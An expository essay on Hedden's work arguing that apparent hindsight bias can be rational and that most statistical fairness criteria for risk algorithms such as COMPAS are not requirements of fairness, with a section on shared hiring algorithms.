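In *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* (2024), Gerken restates Hedden's insights as two principles and objects that psychologists mostly understood them already. Gerken argues that researchers often recognise the principles, use them in their explanations and design studies with them in mind. If so, there is still ample evidence for both biases.

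Fischhoff's paper supports part of this. He writes that a judge who has seen four wars indistinguishable from the one in Nepal, two of them won by the Gurkas, can justifiably raise the probability of a Gurka victory above 50% after learning of another one. Fischhoff allowed that the students' shifts could conceivably reflect this kind of learning, but he doubted it, largely because historians had long complained that hindsight makes events look inevitable. That is a weak reason, and the study's design doesn't provide a better one. Fischhoff assigned the reported outcomes regardless of which was true, so moving towards them was bound to make people worse at guessing how uninformed students had answered. But the students didn't know the reports were uninformative, so given what they had read, it made sense for them to shift their estimates somewhat.

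Dorst has argued that Bayesians should often show what looks like hindsight bias even about their own earlier opinions. Suppose you are guessing how confident Dorst's brother is that Dorst likes broccoli. If you then learn that Dorst does like it, you should raise your guess, because the brother probably knows. The same goes for your own past confidence if you aren't sure exactly how confident you were and you trust your judgment enough to think that you tend to be more confident of things that are true. This fits with Hedden's Impartiality, which treats your earlier self as one more person whose opinions you have to work out.

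An outcome doesn't change what a forecaster predicted, so someone who remembers saying 60% shouldn't revise that number. But someone who has forgotten it can reasonably treat the outcome as a clue to what they said. Fischhoff describes a study in which people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union and, up to six months later, tried to recall their predictions. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had. Some of this could be sensible guesswork, but anyone who shifts their guess too far toward the outcome will underestimate how often they were surprised and learn too little from those surprises.

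The term "hindsight bias" also covers effects that behave differently. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (2022), people who knew the outcome gave it an average probability of 58.85% under the usual hindsight instructions, but 49.22% when asked for a judgment in foresight. At least some of the usual gap may therefore come from how people understand the question. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (2021) reports that ratings of foreseeability fell after the outcome, while memories of earlier expectations shifted towards it. Hedden's definition concerns what the evidence supported, so it fits the foreseeability ratings better than the memories. His argument predicts only the direction of a rational shift, so an experiment can show irrationality only if it shows that people move further than their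 uncertainty warrants, or for the wrong reasons.

### Hiding the outcome from jurors

Researchers and legal scholars have proposed several remedies for hindsight in court, such as asking jurors to think of reasons to expect the opposite of what happened, hiding the outcome from them as far as possible, or leaving liability to judges and experts. Hedden suspects that these may be steps in the wrong direction, because jurors who know the outcome may judge the earlier evidence more accurately. Hastie and Viscusi think it unfair to judge people using information they couldn't have had. But Hedden's juror doesn't expect the railroad to have foreseen the crash, and uses it only as a clue to what the railroad did know. Wittlin makes a similar case to lawyers in *Hindsight Evidence*, arguing that an outcome is relevant to the extent that it was more likely under one side's version of the facts than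 under the other's, and that judges should weigh this relevance against the risk of prejudice before letting a jury hear about the outcome.

Hiding the outcome from jurors improves their estimates only if they would otherwise overshoot by more than the warranted shift. In the invented example, the right response to H is to move from 0.4 to 0.5. A juror who never learns the outcome stays at 0.4, which is 0.1 too low. An informed juror who moves to 0.55 is only 0.05 too high, while one who moves to 0.7 is 0.2 too high. We can't tell from the railroad verdicts whether jurors overshoot by that much, because nobody knows how large a shift was warranted.

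A milder remedy would correct only the excess, but simple instructions don't seem to do even that. *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) describes an experiment in which 24% of people who didn't know the outcome wanted a city to take a precaution against flooding, compared with 56.9% of those who knew that a flood had followed. Special jury instructions didn't remove the effect. Fischhoff's retrospective likewise finds that warnings make no discernible difference, but suggests that helping people reconstruct the earlier point of view might help. Jurors could do this without ignoring the outcome by first asking what the railroad's evidence seemed to support, then how much the crash should change their answer.

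## Applying the outlook to predictive algorithms

Courts across the United States use a program called COMPAS to estimate, from a questionnaire, how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica called it biased because, among people who did not reoffend, it had labelled black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that the program's predictions were equally accurate for both groups.

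Both could be right about the numbers. Suppose a program gives every defendant a score of 0.8 or 0.2, and the scores match the true rates of reoffending in two groups of 100. The first group has 50 people at each score, while the second has 20 at 0.8 and 80 at 0.2. If the program labels everyone at 0.8 high-risk, it wrongly labels 10 of the 50 people in the first group who don't reoffend, or 20%. In the second group, it wrongly labels 4 of 68, or about 6%.

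Several theorems show that the conflict is general. When groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people who do the thing predicted, no algorithm can meet all the popular tests of fairness unless its predictions are perfect. Many scholars concluded that every algorithm must be unfair in some way. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden argues that most of the tests aren't requirements of fairness. He considers eleven statistical criteria, each requiring some relation between predictions and outcomes to be the same for every group. He uses "unfairness" to mean unfairness to individuals because of the group they belong to.

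### People, coins and rooms

Hedden argues from an imaginary case in which everyone is randomly given a coin and then separately assigned at random to room A or room B. The coins have different biases, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on each person's coin as their risk score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. No other method can be expected to do as well, and the algorithm doesn't use the room assignments, so it seems clear that it isn't unfair to anyone because of their room.

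Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. To keep things simple, Hedden supposes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest. Each room then has 10 heads and 10 tails, so the base rates are equal. Even so, the algorithm violates ten of the eleven criteria, each of which requires the two figures in one of these rows to match:

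| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate (tails people predicted heads) | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate (heads people predicted tails) | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Share of heads predictions that are right | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| Share of tails predictions that are right | 7/8 | 3/5 |
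| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 4/20 | 8/20 |
| Share of people predicted heads | 12/20 | 10/20 |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 12/10 | 10/10 |

The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there all have nearly even odds of landing heads, while most of those in room A are strongly biased one way or the other. It satisfies only one criterion, calibration within groups, which requires that in every group, the expected share of people with score x who turn out positive (here, who get heads) is x.

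If a perfectly fair algorithm can violate a criterion even once, that criterion isn't necessary for fairness. Hedden's argument therefore doesn't depend on rooms being much like races, and he doesn't claim that they are. Nobody has oppressed the people in room B, and being there doesn't affect how a coin lands.

### Where evidence comes in

The paper cites none of Hedden's earlier work, so any link to it is inferred. But the same outlook appears in how he states the criteria, which concern expected rather than actual rates because even a fair algorithm can have bad luck. For coins, the expectations come from objective chances. Where there are no objective chances, Hedden suggests using the probabilities a reasonable person would assign if they knew how the algorithm worked.

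His case for calibration is also about evidence. Suppose 70% of the men with a score of 0.7 reoffend but only 50% of the women with that score do. Anyone who knew this would have to read the same score differently depending on the defendant's sex, which Hedden thinks amounts to treating people differently because of their group. Other researchers say a score should "mean the same thing" for everyone, but Hedden thinks it is better to say it should have the same evidential value.

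If reasonable people could assign different probabilities on the same evidence, an algorithm might be calibrated by one reasonable person's standards but not by another's. Uniqueness, which Hedden defends elsewhere, would rule this out. But we would still need to know what evidence the reasonable person has, since someone can know how a program works without having seen its track record.

### What a track record can show

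The track record matters because outcomes are evidence about whether the scores were any good. Suppose 1,000 defendants get a score of 0.2 and 350 of them reoffend. If the score was calibrated and the cases were independent, we should expect about 200, with a standard deviation of

√(1000 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 13

The actual number is nearly 12 standard deviations too high, which is overwhelming evidence that something is wrong with the score.

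A single bad case is much weaker evidence. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the true rate for this score is 0.35, and otherwise trusts the 0.2. One new crime should raise the 10% to about 16%. This is again the rational use of hindsight, since each outcome gives a little evidence of how accurate the score was. Together, 1,000 outcomes favour 0.35 over 0.2 by a factor of more than 10²⁶.

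Real records are harder to interpret. Cases may not be independent, since a recession could push up crime among everyone released that year. The records also usually track arrests, which are only a proxy for crimes. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, a program can match the arrest record perfectly and still overstate that group's risk of committing crimes.

A score can also be inaccurate without being unfair to any group. If, in every group, 35% of the people with a score of 0.2 reoffend, the score is too low but has the same evidential value for everyone. Hedden accepts that fairness may require only that a score have the same evidential value across groups, and that requiring the share of people who reoffend to equal the score is about accuracy.

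### How a calibrated score can waste evidence

Calibration looks a lot like Expert Deference, Hedden's rule for when to adopt someone else's credence, though he doesn't make the comparison. If all you know about a defendant is their group and a calibrated score of 0.2, your credence that they will reoffend should be 0.2. But a calibrated program needn't be an expert in Hedden's sense, because it may lack some of your evidence.

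Suppose a second algorithm ignores the labels on the coins and gives everyone in both rooms a score of 0.5. Half the people in each room get heads, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. They also satisfy the two criteria about average scores, which the label-reading algorithm violates. But anyone who can see that a coin is labeled 0.125 would be foolish to believe that its probability of heads is 0.5. If the designers never gave the algorithm access to the labels, it resembles the biased forgetter, because 0.5 fits the evidence it has.

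Hedden says calibration is probably not enough for fairness, because fairness may also require an algorithm not to use group membership or proxies for it. Scoring everyone 0.5 would meet this requirement because, though wasteful, it doesn't single out either room. The philosopher Benjamin Eva gives an example that would violate it, which Fleisher also discusses in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*. A lender scores applicants purely by zip code in order to turn away black applicants. If black and white applicants from the same zip code default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated for both groups, even though the lender is plainly discriminating.

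A ban on using group membership can also conflict with calibration. Suppose the coins have no labels, but we know every coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of heads and every coin in room B a 0.3 chance. The only way to be calibrated within each room is to score people by their room. Hedden says he would be inclined to give up the ban if the two requirements can't both be necessary. This makes sense if fairness depends on what a score is evidence for, but it will trouble anyone who thinks people have a claim not to be judged by their group.

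### Whether people are like coins

One reply to Hedden centers on that claim. In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) point out that we can work out a coin's bias by tossing it many times. We can't release the same defendant repeatedly, so a program has to estimate their risk from what other people did. Viganò and colleagues accept Hedden's argument for predictions based on a person's own data, but they argue that equal error rates might still be necessary for fairness when predictions depend on other people's data, as they do in nearly all machine learning.

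In a summary also called *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) explains why the source of the data should matter morally. People have a claim to be treated as individuals, and a prediction based on other people's behaviour conflicts with that claim. Other considerations, such as preventing a greater harm, can override the claim, but the prediction must still be fair, which the statistical criteria can help to ensure.

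Fleisher answers with an example in which all the coins from one factory run have the same bias, and someone labels each coin using past tosses of other coins from its run. Although the labels now depend on data about other coins, the algorithm seems just as fair as before. Hedden's own paper also gives an example without coins, in which defendants are sorted into two rooms at random. Any calibrated algorithm that predicts reoffending, however it was trained, may have different error rates in the two rooms, but it isn't unfair to anyone because of their room.

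So it seems that the source of the data can't justify treating the criteria as general requirements. Someone could still hold that equal error rates are necessary only for groups with a history of oppression, and examples with random rooms can't refute that. But they would need to explain how that history makes the algorithm itself unfair, rather than the society that uses it.

Another way to defend error-rate criteria is to revise them. Equalized odds requires false positive and false negative rates both to be equal across groups. The standard version sorts people by what they later do. A revised version sorts them by whether they qualified for a given treatment when the decision was made. Among qualified people, the chance of a mistake must be the same in every group, and likewise among unqualified people. If having a coin biased towards heads qualifies someone for a heads prediction, the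 label-reading algorithm classifies everyone correctly. Its error rates are then zero in both rooms, so Hedden's example is not a counterexample to the revised version.

The revision keeps Hedden's point that how the coin lands is the wrong standard. But it measures the algorithm against people's true risk at the time, which can differ from what the evidence supports. Disadvantage often makes low-risk people look risky on the evidence, for instance because they have few legal ways to earn a living. An algorithm that weighs this evidence correctly may still misjudge more low-risk people in a poor group than in a rich one, which is unfair under the revised criterion.

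Hedden's best response is that the unfairness lies in the conditions that made the evidence misleading. The revised criterion also loses much of what made statistical criteria attractive, since a record of who reoffended doesn't show who was low-risk when the court decided. But a low-risk defendant whom a court detains because poverty made them look dangerous has a serious complaint, and it isn't obvious that the complaint is only about society.

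### A violated criterion as a warning sign

Even if unequal error rates aren't unfair in themselves, they can be a sign of unfairness. Hedden concedes this briefly, and Fleisher builds an account on it. On Fleisher's account, violating a fairness criterion is evidence of unfairness in the way that fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence of guilt. The prints are worth checking, even though an innocent person's prints can be on the weapon and a murderer can wear gloves.

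The strength of the evidence depends on what we should expect to see if everything were fair. Suppose a random draw splits Hedden's 40 people into two rooms of 20. Room A would get every 0.75 coin and every 0.125 coin about once in 138 billion draws. A reviewer who saw the different error rates this split produces should therefore suspect that someone had sorted the coins, but the algorithm could still be perfectly fair.

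COMPAS seems to be a similar case. The police rearrest a larger share of black defendants than of other defendants, so a calibrated program is bound to have unequal error rates. Once we know this, we learn little more about the program from the unequal rates. But Fleisher thinks they are strong evidence that the wider system is unfair, because the difference in rearrests reflects unequal opportunities, biased policing or both. In pretrial detention, where a false positive means needless imprisonment, he thinks one might judge that this evidence outweighs the reassurance from calibration.

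Fleisher also warns against removing the evidence of a problem without solving the problem. For example, raising white defendants' scores could equalise COMPAS's false positive rates, but it would wrongly label more white defendants high-risk and leave black defendants no better off.

He treats calibration the same way. Suppose a city wants to remove lead paint, which is more common in the homes of its black residents. Missing a contaminated house could poison a child and treating a clean one costs little, so the city's program gives every house the maximum score of 10. A 10 then goes with a higher chance of lead in black residents' homes than in white residents' homes, which violates calibration, yet nobody has grounds for complaint. Hedden could reply that calibration is a requirement on predictions, and that giving every house a 10 is a decision to treat them all rather than an estimate.

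### Fair predictions and just decisions

Hedden separates predictions from decisions throughout the fairness paper. People can use a fair algorithm for terrible purposes or to make decisions that worsen an existing injustice. He compares this to a congestion charge, which reduces traffic but takes a larger share of income from poorer drivers. A government could cut taxes for low earners instead of complicating the charge with exemptions. Similarly, it may be better to leave an accurate algorithm alone and change criminal justice policy, pay reparations or use different risk thresholds for different groups.

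The example of the judge from earlier sections shows how a threshold can move while the scores stay the same. With the values used earlier, the judge should release anyone whose risk is below 0.25. If detaining people from one neighbourhood does extra damage because so many of its residents are already in jail, detention there might be worth −4 instead of 0. The threshold for that neighbourhood would then rise to 0.35. This fits Hedden's account of the subjective ought, since the judge's values have changed but the credences haven't.

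The separation isn't perfect. Hedden mentions philosophers who think that a belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it. In their standard example, a woman at the historian John Hope Franklin's own dinner party in 1995 mistook him for a member of staff and asked him to fetch her coat. The remedies may also be unavailable, since a company that sells risk scores can't reform the tax code and can only advise courts about thresholds. Hedden accepts that in some such cases we have good reason to modify a fair algorithm or stop using it. But he thinks we should then say that fairness in prediction isn't all that matters, not that the algorithm was unfair.

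### When every institution uses the same algorithm

An algorithm that is harmless in one office might do damage if every office used it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) examine this worry, mostly as it applies to hiring. Manish Raghavan, an MIT researcher, had earlier helped prove one of the impossibility theorems. PhilPeople lists the paper as forthcoming in *Philosophical Perspectives*.

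The most common objection to a shared hiring algorithm is that anyone it underrates will be shut out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Under a shared algorithm, the second-ranked candidate can be hired by the second firm, since the first has already taken the favourite. Separate algorithms can also leave out someone they all rank second, if each firm has a different favourite. A shared algorithm that ranked every member of some group at the bottom would shut out the whole group, but if no algorithm is that biased, only a mixture of algorithms could shut out the whole group.

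*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from real hiring. It covers about 4 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by models from one vendor, pymetrics. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation every time, more than independent decisions would produce. Applicants would need to apply for 25 positions to bring that share below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

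This doesn't refute Hedden and Raghavan, because they care about who ends up with a job, not who gets past the screening. But their main models assume that every firm can consider every candidate. Most people apply to only a few firms, so it matters more if the same program turns them down at each one.

Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that a shared algorithm wastes information. When ten firms use their own algorithms, they produce ten separate estimates of each candidate, and the errors in those estimates partly cancel out. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, had already shown that a shared algorithm can make hiring worse overall even if it is more accurate than any firm's own. Sharing also makes other firms' opinions less informative. Ten job offers are normally good evidence that a candidate is strong, but if all ten are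 based on the same score, they are no better evidence than a single offer.

As a remedy, they propose combining the separate algorithms into one. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms made the best hires when they all used the average of the separate estimates. Firms with separate algorithms did almost as well, and firms that shared a single ordinary algorithm did worst. This fits Hedden's view that beliefs should reflect total evidence, though the authors doubt that combining algorithms is always practical.

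A shared algorithm can also stop institutions from learning. If it underrates someone, nobody hires them, so nobody sees the good work that would have exposed the mistake. In another set of simulations, firms with separate algorithms learned more about which candidates were good than firms with one ordinary shared algorithm. Combining the separate algorithms' information made up for this disadvantage of sharing.

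Hedden and Raghavan leave criminal justice for future work. Their main reply to the worry about exclusion doesn't apply there, because firms have a fixed number of jobs to fill, while a court that releases one defendant doesn't have to detain another. If every court relied on the same mistaken score, they could all detain people who should have gone free. The courts would also have trouble noticing the mistake, because they can't observe what someone in jail would have done if released.
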